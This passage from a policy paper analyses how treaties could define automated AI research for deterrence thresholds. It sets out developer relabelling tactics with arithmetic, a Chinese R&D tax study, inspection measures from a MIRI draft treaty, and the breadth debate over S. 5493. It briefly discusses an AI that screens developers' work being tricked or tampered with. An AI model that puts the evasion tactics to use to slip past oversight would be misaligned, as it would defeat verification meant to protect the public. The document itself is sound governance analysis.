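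The drawback of this rule is that a developer could direct its mathematicians towards problems it expects to be useful for training. A project to find a faster form of attention should count from the start, whichever department runs it, because its subject is the architecture of AI models. More general problems, such as matrix multiplication, are doubtful cases, but leaving them out until a developer applies the results would weaken the threshold only slightly.

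### The exemption and the general scientist

Medicine provides the best argument for exempting other sciences. OpenAI says a new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and a threshold that discouraged automated biology could delay treatments for reasons unrelated to the speed of AI progress. The protein results suggest that the benefit is real but limited so far. Binding to a target is an early step, and researchers must still show that a protein is specific, stable, active and safe. AI can shorten the design work without shortening a clinical trial. Biology also has its own dangers, which is why SecureBio tested OpenAI's model for misuse, but an automation threshold for AI research is the wrong way to control them.

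However, a general system that can automate science may already be an automated AI researcher. CSET lists the tasks of a research scientist at an AI company as forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting unexpected results, choosing among ideas, allocating computing power and designing benchmarks. Most of these are also part of a chemist's job. A developer with 50,000 chips running general-purpose agents on drug discovery could switch the agents to AI research in an afternoon by changing their instructions. If the same chips were running RFdiffusion, the developer would first have to replace the model. A rival that wants early warning therefore has reason to care about the agents even while they work only on drugs.

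Engineering skills carry over almost completely from other sciences to AI research, but the case that judgement does is weaker. A proof checker can correct a model that proves theorems, while a researcher who wants to know whether a training method will still work in a much larger model may have to wait weeks for the result of an expensive experiment. Good results in mathematics or biology are therefore a reason to test a system on AI research, but they can't replace that test. Treating every capable scientific model as an automated AI researcher would also put several companies over the threshold immediately, whatever they were using their models for.

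The MIRI draft has separate rules for the subject of research and the AI that does it. Its research article restricts certain subjects, while its limit on training prevents anyone from building a much more capable general AI scientist. That limit is about a quarter of the computation that Scher and colleagues estimate DeepSeek-R1 needed. People could still use existing models under monitoring. An automation threshold doesn't limit training, so its exemption for other sciences has to cover both the subject and the AI doing the research.

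Under a share trigger, drafters can exempt other sciences by subject, as long as developers report how many chips their general-purpose agents use for those sciences. Inspectors could then notice if a large part of that capacity moved to AI research. Under the stricter activity trigger, an exemption by subject has no effect, because the trigger depends on what a system can do. A model that could run the whole cycle of frontier AI research would set off the trigger even if its owner had only used it to design proteins.

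## How a narrow definition invites relabelling

Every exemption from an automation threshold gives developers a reason to describe their work as the exempt kind. Relabelling means describing or reorganising the same work so that it falls on the other side of the boundary. The new description may be accurate, which makes relabelling harder to punish than a false report. Handing work back to people is different because it actually lowers AI's share, which may be what rival states want.

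A narrow definition makes relabelling easier because closely related work lies just outside the boundary. Under a 93% share trigger, a developer at 93.7% could face sanctions or sabotage, while one at 92.9% would face nothing. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention. A government that wants its own laboratories to win may help them understate it.

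### The same work under other names

The table shows five ways a developer could take its data generation out of scope without changing what its staff and AI systems produce.

| Form | What the developer does | Definition it gets round |
|---|---|---|
| New stated purpose | Says the tasks are for a tutoring product, then trains on them | Purpose test |
| Different department | Moves the team from research to marketing, where it does "content production" | Definitions by job or team |
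| Contractor or subsidiary | Turns the team into a separate company and buys its output | Actor test |
| Another country | Moves the team to a country outside the agreement | Any test limited to members' territory |
| Different stage | Calls the tasks an "evaluation" of a finished model, then trains on them | List test that names stages |

Moving staff between departments may be the easiest way to relabel research. Chan and colleagues suggest counting AI researchers but leaving out staff who build products on top of existing AI systems, along with business, marketing and legal staff. That is sensible in a survey, but under a threshold, a company could take the engineers who build its coding agent out of the count by moving them to the product division, even if its researchers used the agent all day.

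The EU's AI Act already gives different duties to firms that provide AI systems and firms that deploy them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes an incentive for firms to shift between such roles to avoid the heavier duties.

None of the five relabellings directly avoids an effect test, because a new name doesn't change how much the data improves a model. The developer would have to dispute the size of the effect instead, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

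### How little work has to move

In the invented example, a developer does 1,000 units of work a year and the agreed threshold is 93%. The developer has crossed it when core model research, infrastructure and data generation are all in scope.

| What the developer changes | Units AI does / units in scope | AI's share | Above 93%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 562 / 600 | 93.7% | Yes |
| Reclassifies data generation as content production | 415 / 450 | 92.2% | No |
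| Keeps data generation and adds alignment research | 622 / 700 | 88.9% | No |

A developer can get below the automation threshold without changing how anyone works. It can hide highly automated work by labelling it as something other than AI research, or add work that people still do to what it counts as AI research.

It need not move a whole department. AI does 562 units, and 93% of 600 is 558, so the excess is 4. If one fully automated unit leaves the scope, AI's total falls by 1, but the amount the threshold allows also falls by 0.93, so the excess shrinks by only 0.07. If one unit of purely human work enters the scope, the excess shrinks by 0.93. With A units of AI work, W units in scope and a threshold T, the developer needs to do one of the following:

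hide (A − T × W) / (1 − T) units of fully automated work, or

add (A − T × W) / T units of purely human work.

Here that means hiding about 57 units or adding about 4.3 units of human work. Adding human work is 13 times as efficient, and would be 99 times as efficient at a threshold of 99%. Inspectors who looked only for missing work would therefore overlook the more efficient method.

A developer can also avoid a trigger set at 97% of an activity by padding that category with human work. Suppose AI does 147 of the developer's 150 units of data generation, or 98%. If the developer also counts two units of human customer surveys as data generation, AI's share falls to 147 / 152, or 96.7%, which is below the trigger.

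### Chinese firms at a tax threshold

Tax records show how firms behave when a reward depends on how much of their spending they call research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies InnoCom, a programme that lowers the corporate tax rate of qualifying high-tech firms to 15%. The ordinary rate for Chinese-owned firms was 33% until a 2008 reform and 25% afterwards.

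To qualify, a firm must report R&D spending above a set fraction of its sales. The minimum was 5% for every firm before the reform, and then became 6% for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. Firms must also meet conditions on staff and products, and pass a special audit.

Chen and colleagues used tax returns from 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Without the tax cut, the number of firms should change smoothly as R&D spending rises relative to sales. Instead, firms in each size group bunched at their own group's threshold and not at the others. Large foreign-owned firms, which had low tax rates before 2008, showed no clear bunching until the reform removed those rates, and then they bunched at 3%.

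The researchers fitted a smooth curve to firms far from the thresholds to estimate what the distribution would have looked like without the programme. By this estimate, the programme raised reported R&D relative to sales in 2011 by about 25% among large firms in the affected range, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

Some of the increase was relabelling. Chinese accounting rules put R&D under administrative expenses, along with expenses such as office salaries and business travel. If a firm reclassifies a travel bill as R&D, its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. Chen and colleagues found abrupt drops in these other expenses at the thresholds. For large firms, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to report.

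The drop alone doesn't establish how much firms relabelled, because those that joined the programme differed from those that did not. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm chooses between doing more research, relabelling other costs and ignoring the programme, and fitted it to the data on large firms. They estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D on average, with 4.3% for firms at the tenth percentile and 42.3% for those at the ninetieth.

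Relabelling made up 24.2% of all the R&D these firms reported, but a larger share of the increase. In the model, the median participating firm raised its real research by 16.4%. If a firm like this reports 100 yuan of R&D, of which 24.2 are relabelled, its real research is 75.8 yuan, and without the programme it would have spent about 65. Relabelling then accounts for about 24 of the extra 35 yuan, or roughly 70%. This estimate is crude because it combines an average with a median.

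Some firms may also have cut their administrative costs or started to record research more carefully, which would produce the same drop. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was real, their other estimates barely changed.

### What carries over to states

The firms knew they would face an audit but still relabelled costs where the categories existed only in their own books. Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms manipulated their sales figures, which the tax authority could compare with invoices from their business partners. A threshold that relies on a developer's own categories is likely to be open to the same relabelling.

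Higher stakes should lead to more relabelling. In the model, with the R&D threshold set at 6%, cutting the preferential tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled fraction by almost ten percentage points. Sanctions or sabotage would matter more to a developer than a tax cut, although it would also have more to lose if a rival caught it. Small exaggerations cost firms little in the model, but the cost rose quickly with the size of the exaggeration. The developer above needs only a small one, since it has to add fewer than five units to 600.

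The percentages don't apply to AI developers, because the Chinese firms wanted to report more research, while a developer would want to report less automation. The method doesn't apply either, since it needs data from thousands of firms to reveal a cluster and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A rival with access to one developer's accounts could still look for a fall in one category and a matching rise in another.

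The Chinese tax case differs most from an AI threshold in who checks compliance. China's tax authority can demand a firm's books and wants the revenue, whereas the government best placed to inspect an AI developer may want the developer to stay below the threshold. China tightened enforcement in 2008 by replacing local certification with a joint review by national bodies, but no higher authority could do this for rival states.

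### Boundaries tied to chips and money

The result on sales suggests basing the boundary on things outsiders can check, such as chips, electricity and payments. Chan and colleagues propose one such measure, the share of a company's R&D spending that goes to computing. This share should rise as AI replaces staff, and companies already have the figures. But it rises too when a developer pays more for its chips or starts a larger training run, even if people do as much of the research as before. It also depends on which spending counts as R&D, so drafters would need to apply it to the whole company to prevent relabelling.

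A boundary based on chip counts has a different gap, because it could miss the invention of a new method even though it would catch the late tests. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so developers also need bigger tests, which are easier to detect. The gap is smaller for automated research than for human research, because a large population of AI systems doing research also needs chips to run on.

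Any limit on the size of a cluster also gives developers a reason to split their chips into smaller clusters. The MIRI draft treaty would require monitoring of every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips. Article V forbids breaking up a cluster to get under the limit or rotating smaller sets of chips among sites to evade monitoring. States would have to update a register of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. These rules would be a considerable burden for cloud companies, which constantly replace equipment, but would at least make an unexplained move a violation in itself.

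### Clauses for split and outsourced work

A developer can divide a training run among several cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares this with structuring, a long-standing problem for banks in which customers divide a large payment into small ones to avoid a reporting limit. A single provider can fairly easily detect a run spread over its own data centres. Detecting a run divided among several providers would require them to pool commercially sensitive information about their customers, which might break antitrust law. Each provider must also be able to recognise training on its own chips, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out, and a customer can try to disguise it.

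An automation threshold could instead count split or outsourced work towards the total of the developer that uses it, as with training tasks bought from a contractor. Selling the data team to a subsidiary would then not change the developer's total.

Such a clause would leave the developer dependent on its suppliers' records. Suppose the subsidiary reports that AI did 60% of the 150 units of data work, when the true figure is 98%. The developer's automated share would appear to be 505 / 600, or 84.2%, and the developer would have no reason to question the report. Drafters could treat purchased work as fully automated unless the supplier proves otherwise. Suppliers would then have to reveal some of their methods, and it would be better to show them to an independent auditor than to a customer that could copy them.

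The clause would still miss work that nobody pays for. A former subsidiary might publish a method, and the developer could adopt it like any other published result. Purchases made through an intermediary in a country outside the agreement would also be hard to trace.

### A category for unexplained work

Drafters can also put the burden of proof on developers by adding a residual category that covers any work unless the developer shows it is not AI research. Renaming the work would then not exempt it without evidence that the work itself had changed.

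However, if everything in the residual category counts equally, the rule can help the developer under a share trigger. The developer could leave the work of its chip designers and safety researchers unexplained, and the work those people do would lower the AI share. With all six activities in scope, the AI share for the developer in the example is 84.2%.

The rule therefore needs opposite defaults for AI work and human work. Unexplained AI work would count, while human work would count only if the developer showed that a covered project needed it. Suppose the developer says that its 150 units of data generation are content production but can't document this. The 147 units done by AI would still count, but the three done by humans would not. The AI share would then be 562 / 597, or 94.1%, higher than if the developer had reported the work honestly.

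This is probably the most effective of the paper rules, but it is hard on honest companies with poor records. It would also count work that a developer isn't allowed to explain, such as a secret military contract. It would not stop a developer from hiring people to do work that a covered project technically needs but could easily do without.

Under an activity trigger, the category could only give a state reason to ask questions, because the state can't say which activity AI has automated without knowing what the work is.

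### Declarations

All these rules depend on what developers declare. The Chinese relabelling was visible because the tax returns showed other administrative expenses as well as R&D. A developer's declaration should likewise cover the whole company, including work it considers out of scope. If data generation fell from 150 units to none while content production rose from none to 150, an inspector would know to ask whether the same work had been relabelled. The agreement could also require a developer that changed its categories to report under both the old and the new ones for a year.

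Chan and colleagues point out that companies may define task categories differently, which would make their figures hard to compare. They suggest that outside organisations check the results or collect the data with a standard method. They also recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect trade secrets, but a threshold needs figures for each developer, because a total could hide the fact that one of them had crossed it.

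Scher suggests having several employees from different divisions, perhaps five or more, sign a statement that no prohibited research is under way. Under an automation threshold, they could confirm that the categories match what their teams do. This would take little effort, and more people would have to lie to hide relabelling.

Declarations are weakest at the start, because a developer that expects a threshold can relabel its work before the first report, and later reports will then show no change in category. A new project also has no earlier category to compare with.

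### Article IX: interviews, employment records and auditors

The MIRI draft goes beyond paperwork. Article IX would have each state set up or empower an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to the restricted areas, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. The international body that defines restricted research would add checks of its own, and the article proposes three:

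- The United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighbouring fields. The researcher's home state could observe, to prevent misconduct.
- Inspectors would keep track of where these people work.
- The two countries would place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories and projects that closely resemble restricted research.

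Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Including everyone who attends the top AI conferences would raise the number to about 70,000, and including the main chip companies would raise it to around a million. Checking a threshold limited to core model research might therefore require a few thousand interviews, while checking one that included chip design could require many more.

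Employment records are good evidence that work has moved to another department, company or country. If 60 people from a developer's data team all joined a new content company in the same month, inspectors would notice without reading any code. There is a precedent for concern about where specialists work. The International Science and Technology Center has funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists since 1994, partly to keep them from selling their skills. Employment records would not reveal that work had been given a new stated purpose, because nobody changes jobs in that case.

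Interviews can reveal a new purpose, since an inspector can ask people what they do all day and which models use the results. For an automation threshold, the inspector would also ask how much of the work those people did themselves. An observer from the researcher's home state may protect the researcher from bullying, but may also discourage candid answers, especially if that state helped with the relabelling.

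Auditors would see the most of a developer's work. Permanent inspection of private companies has a precedent, since the American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978. But auditors would put a developer's secrets at risk, and they would need a definition to apply. If the agreement doesn't specify whether writing an evaluation counts as data generation, an American and a Chinese auditor could watch the same team and disagree about how to classify its work.

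All three measures have a deeper limitation for automated research, because Scher and colleagues designed them for a ban on research that people mostly still do. AI agents have no employment history, and inspectors have to rely on logs or the few human supervisors to learn about the agents' work. The number of supervisors falls as a developer approaches full automation. Scher and colleagues note that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, but that monitoring them intensively raises fewer legal and ethical objections.

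In one of Scher's proposals, an AI would screen all of a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. It would classify the work by its content, whatever the developer's departments called it. Inspectors would have to make sure that the developer submitted everything and that nobody had tricked or tampered with the AI. Both sides would also have to trust how it classified borderline cases.

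Whistleblowers might be the best source on deliberate relabelling, because somebody has to decide on the new names and tell the staff. Article X of the MIRI draft would protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Scher would also pay them, following an American programme that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected in securities cases and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

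Inspectors would still need to check a tip. Under Article X, they could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But each inspection would need the consent of every member of the treaty's governing council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratories.

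## How a broad definition takes in the wider economy

States could counter relabelling by widening the definition until renaming work, or moving it to another department, no longer takes it out of scope. If all software counts, a developer gains nothing by calling its training code a product. But as the definition widens, it also covers a rapidly growing number of people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

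### From 5,000 people to 47 million

Scher and colleagues used headcounts to judge whether inspectors could interview researchers. The same headcounts show roughly how many people each broader definition adds. The last column assumes that 500 inspectors each interview four people a day.

| Who is in scope | People | Multiple of the first row | Time to interview everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 1 | 2.5 working days |
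| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 14 | 7 weeks |
| Employees of chip-related companies | 1 million | 200 | 2 years |
| Professional software developers | 47 million | 9,400 | 94 years |

The first figure is based on published credits. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5, Google listed 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and Meta listed 559 for Llama 3. Papers on the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 list another 544 authors, for a total of 2,708. Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough to count, so Scher and colleagues raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for them and other companies. Such lists can include people who helped only briefly and leave out contractors, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

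Scher and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at the figure of 70,000 conference attendees. A count of attendees would also include students and recruiters, and might include people twice if they went to two conferences.

The figure of one million is the roughest as a measure of chip research. It rounds up the total staff of ten companies, which comes to 896,000 people based on counts from different years. Samsung and Huawei employ more than half of them, and both also make phones and many other products. Scher and colleagues think that the core technical staff are a small part of the total, and that the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand. An entry for "the chip industry" would therefore add about a million people, while an entry limited to AI chip design might add fewer people than the leading AI companies employ.

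The 47 million is an estimate of the number of professional software developers in 2025, again given without a calculation. Scher and colleagues put the number of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions. They mention the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and the 4.8 million people who have taken a popular online machine learning course.

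The four groups overlap, and none of the counts is precise. But even if the leading companies had 15,000 researchers, a definition that included all software developers would still cover about 3,000 times as many people.

### What businesses spend

Spending figures give smaller multiples, because they count only research and development (R&D). The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, surveys about 46,000 companies a year. Its *Executive Summary* reports that American businesses spent $65 billion on AI R&D and $302 billion on software R&D in 2023. These were about 9% and 42% of the $722 billion in total business R&D reported in NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. A company can report the same project in both categories, so adding the two figures would count some spending twice.

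The National Science Board (2025), which oversees the foundation, divides the 2022 figures by industry.

| Industry | AI R&D | Software R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Information, including software publishers | $15.8 billion | $157.9 billion |
| Computers and electronics, including chips | $8.1 billion | $36.5 billion |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | $6.2 billion | $28.8 billion |
| Cars, aircraft and other transport equipment | $2.0 billion | $8.9 billion |
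| Finance and insurance | $0.9 billion | $16.2 billion |
| All industries | $37.0 billion | $291.7 billion |

In 2022, widening the definition from AI to software multiplied the national total by about eight and the part for banks and insurers by 18. More than half of each national total comes from statistical adjustments for companies that did not respond, so small differences between industries mean little.

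Even the AI column covers far more than frontier research. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024. The definition of AI that NCSES publishes with the survey's methods includes speech recognition, biometrics, website product recommendations, and sales forecasting software. A treaty that borrowed this definition would cover a supermarket chain's demand-forecasting software.

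Companies also disagree about what the survey's definition of R&D means. In the 2023 survey, some removed spending that they decided did not qualify, and NCSES says this meaningfully lowered the national total. They made these changes in a confidential survey where nobody faced sanctions over the answer, so a threshold with serious consequences would probably lead to larger changes in what companies report.

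Today's figures are almost certainly higher. The St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026) describes AI-related R&D spending as surging. Gibson's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026) reports OECD data showing that the largest corporate R&D investors increased their spending in 2025, while government research budgets fell by 2.7% after inflation.

### False alarms and pretexts

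Under an activity trigger, a broad scope produces many crossings of no strategic importance. Suppose a narrow definition covers five developers, and each has a 5% chance per year of crossing the written line without coming near full automation of frontier research. That gives one false alarm every four years on average. If there is also a 20% chance each year of a real case, about 44% of alarms are real.

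If a broad definition covers 5,000 companies, each with the same 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, there are 250 false alarms a year, or about one every working day. Only one alarm in 1,250 is real. And 5% is a low estimate for a broad definition, since many ordinary companies already use agents for work that an entry such as "software engineering" would include.

If a state declared this line and then ignored 249 crossings as false alarms, a rival would have little reason to expect a response to the next one, even if that one was not a false alarm.

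The state could also respond selectively, which some strategists might see as an advantage because it could overlook harmless crossings and act on the few that worried it, including routes to automation that nobody had foreseen. But deterrence works by giving the other side a reason to hold back, and a developer that is over the line whatever it does can't make itself safer by keeping people in its frontier research. Its government also can't tell which of the many crossings would bring an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence can survive some vagueness about where a line lies, but their example is a cyberattack so destructive that no rival has tried it. Businesses would cross a broadly defined automation line every working day, so neither side would have that kind of restraint to build on.

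Selective enforcement also lets a state choose when to act. The dispute over Iraq's weapons is a precedent. In November 2002 the UN Security Council declared that Iraq was, and had long been, in "material breach" of its duty to disarm. The United States and Britain invaded four months later, arguing that the breach had revived a 1990 authorisation of force. France and Russia disputed that argument. Under a broad automation threshold, every country with a software industry would be in continuous breach. A state that feared falling behind could wait until its rival's newest data centre was nearly finished, then cite a breach that had begun years earlier. The rival could do the same, because the first state's companies would also be in breach.

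### Late warnings

A broad scope causes a different problem under a share trigger, because it can delay the trigger until long after AI has taken over core model research. Suppose AI does 80% of that research today and its share rises by ten percentage points a year. The share passes a threshold of 93% after about 16 months and reaches 100% after two years. Now suppose the scope also includes nine times as much ordinary software work, where AI does 50% today and its share rises at the same pace. The combined share starts at 53% and takes about four years and three months to reach 93%. By then, AI has been doing all the core research for more than two years.

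The opposite error is also possible. If AI took over routine programming faster than research, the combined share would pass 93% while people still did much of the research that worries rivals. In both cases the figure would mainly track how quickly ordinary companies adopt AI.

A broad scope also treats similar laboratories differently according to who owns them. Suppose two laboratories each do 200 units of core model research, 95% of it by AI. One is independent and is over the 93% threshold. The other belongs to a company that also does 1,800 units of ordinary software work, 70% of it by AI. If the threshold counts all software, the company's share is 1,450 / 2,000, or 72.5%. A government could therefore keep a laboratory below the threshold by merging it with a large software company that has automated less of its work.

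### The dispute over S. 5493

The fullest public argument about breadth concerns an American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw any system with a listed "precursor" trait. Del Schlangen argues in Reason that, by the sponsors' own account, the ban would cover today's leading models. In the bill's September 2026 press release, Sanders and Casar said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list, so Schlangen's argument doesn't depend on how much acceleration counts as "great".

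In their press release, the sponsors described models that people still supervise as able to automate research. This supports the broader reading, though a press release is not a statute, and a court might limit the ban to systems that can run the whole research process. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Since the bill also bans possession, a bank that installed a capable coding agent on its own computers might have to consider whether it was risking criminal liability.

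The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects mainly to how long the Sanders-Casar ban would last and which future systems it would cover, whereas Schlangen is concerned with systems already in use. Marcus (2026) made his case in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on the day Sanders and Casar announced the plan, almost three weeks before they unveiled the bill. He supports a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, but he calls a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI "too broad" and thinks it would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also considers the plan naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, which he fears would let authoritarians manipulate the rules.

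The sponsors reply that the bill has a limited target. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes a new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems, so a model with a banned capability would not necessarily have to be scrapped.

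These answers rebut the charge that the bill would ban all AI, but not Schlangen's narrower charge, because a ban can spare most AI systems and still cover every leading general-purpose model. Some traits are also more practical to remove than others. A developer might train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but the ability to automate AI research consists largely of programming and running experiments, which many customers pay for.

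Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he told an interviewer might attract Republican support. It would presumably drop other traits from the list, such as the ability to deceive people or help design weapons, but keep the one at the centre of Schlangen's argument. The bill would be narrower in practice only if it defined AI research and specified how much of it a system must automate.

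Within the United States, prosecutors can use discretion and Congress can amend a bad definition. But the September press release would have been more dangerous if the United States and China had already adopted the bill's wording as an automation threshold. Two American legislators would have announced that American companies had crossed it, and a Chinese official who wanted to justify sabotage could have quoted them.

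### Limits on a broad definition

Drafters can keep a broad definition of AI research and add a limit on where it applies. Four limits are common in existing proposals, and each covers some activities it should leave out and misses others it should cover.

| Limit | Work it wrongly leaves out | Work it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum computing power | A small team developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers | An intelligence agency's codebreaking on a large cluster |
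| Named developers | Frontier research at a company missing from the list | A named company's work on protein structures |
| General-purpose models only | Building a specialised program that invents training methods | A shop adapting a free chatbot to answer its customers |
| Exemption for applications | Building a coding agent for sale | Teaching a general model to follow long hospital records |

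Covering only work above a minimum level of computing power would spare nearly all businesses. Scher and colleagues accept that this limit would miss some research, since alternatives to current machine learning might need only a few people and common hardware. This gap, too, matters less for automated research than for human research. They also expect that some military and intelligence data centres would exceed their limit of 16 H100-equivalents while doing nothing related to AI. They would give inspectors less physical access to these sites and rely more on automated checks, but admit that other countries might find this unfair.

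Computing power is a better basis for a limit than the number of employees, because automation doesn't reduce the need for it. A cut-off at 250 employees would exempt most companies and still cover most of the spending. NCSES's *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector* reports that, among American companies with at least ten employees, those with 250 or more did 89% of business R&D on AI in 2021 but made up only 12% of the companies active in it. But the Kimi K2 paper has only 168 authors, so an independent team of that size could build a strong model and stay below the cut-off. A developer would also become more likely to fall below it as AI replaced its staff, which is when the threshold should apply.

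A list of named developers is easy to apply, but it can be incomplete from the start. The summary of Khanna's bill names only four companies, and 1,103 of the 2,708 contributors in Scher and colleagues' count worked on models from other companies. About half of those contributors worked on models from Meta, an American company that Congress could easily have named. Everything the listed companies do is in scope unless the drafters add a second limit. Google DeepMind's work on AlphaFold would count, although a university could continue the same work.

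Limiting the definition to work on general-purpose models excludes the supermarket's demand forecasts and the bank's fraud detection, which makes this the most useful of the four limits for narrowing the broad official statistics. It still includes many companies that adapt free general-purpose models for their own use, and some of Hugging Face's millions of users who do the same as a hobby, though none of this brings full automation of frontier research closer. A rarer but more serious problem is that the limit can exclude relevant work. A developer could build a program whose only skill was inventing better training methods, and that work would be out of scope because the program wasn't general-purpose. The program would come under the threshold only when the developer used it on a general-purpose model.

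Exemptions for applications protect medicine and industry, but they would also cover a coding agent that its maker sells to customers and uses for its own research. The MIRI draft's condition that exempt work must not advance general capabilities would cover fewer such cases, but it also excludes some harmless projects. A hospital might train a general model to keep track of a patient's history over hundreds of pages. Following long documents is a general capability, so the project could lose its exemption even if the hospital never shared the model.

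Marcus recommends wording from the physicist Anthony Aguirre that combines two limits. Developers could continue to build narrow tools, as well as systems well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and the ability to act independently. To build anything else, they would have to convince an independent authority that they could control it. This would exempt the shop's chatbot, which a definition limited only to general-purpose models would still cover. But if a few approved projects kept advancing the frontier, a system equal to today's best would be well below it within a few years, and anyone could build one without approval. A threshold could avoid this by always comparing systems with the models of a particular year.

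Adding limits to the definition excludes more irrelevant work, but also more relevant work. Suppose each of three limits wrongly excludes 10% of relevant work and wrongly includes 10% of irrelevant work, and that these errors are independent. If work must meet all three limits to count, the definition includes only 0.1% of irrelevant work but misses about 27% of relevant work. Real errors would overlap, so the definition would include more irrelevant work and miss less relevant work than this.

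Accepting some gaps to reduce false alarms can still make sense for an activity trigger, because each false alarm is a possible pretext and a developer that automated its whole research programme would be unlikely to avoid the trigger through one gap. A share trigger could still work without the missing 27% if AI did about the same proportion of that work as of the rest. But the developer would know where the gaps were and could put its most automated work there.
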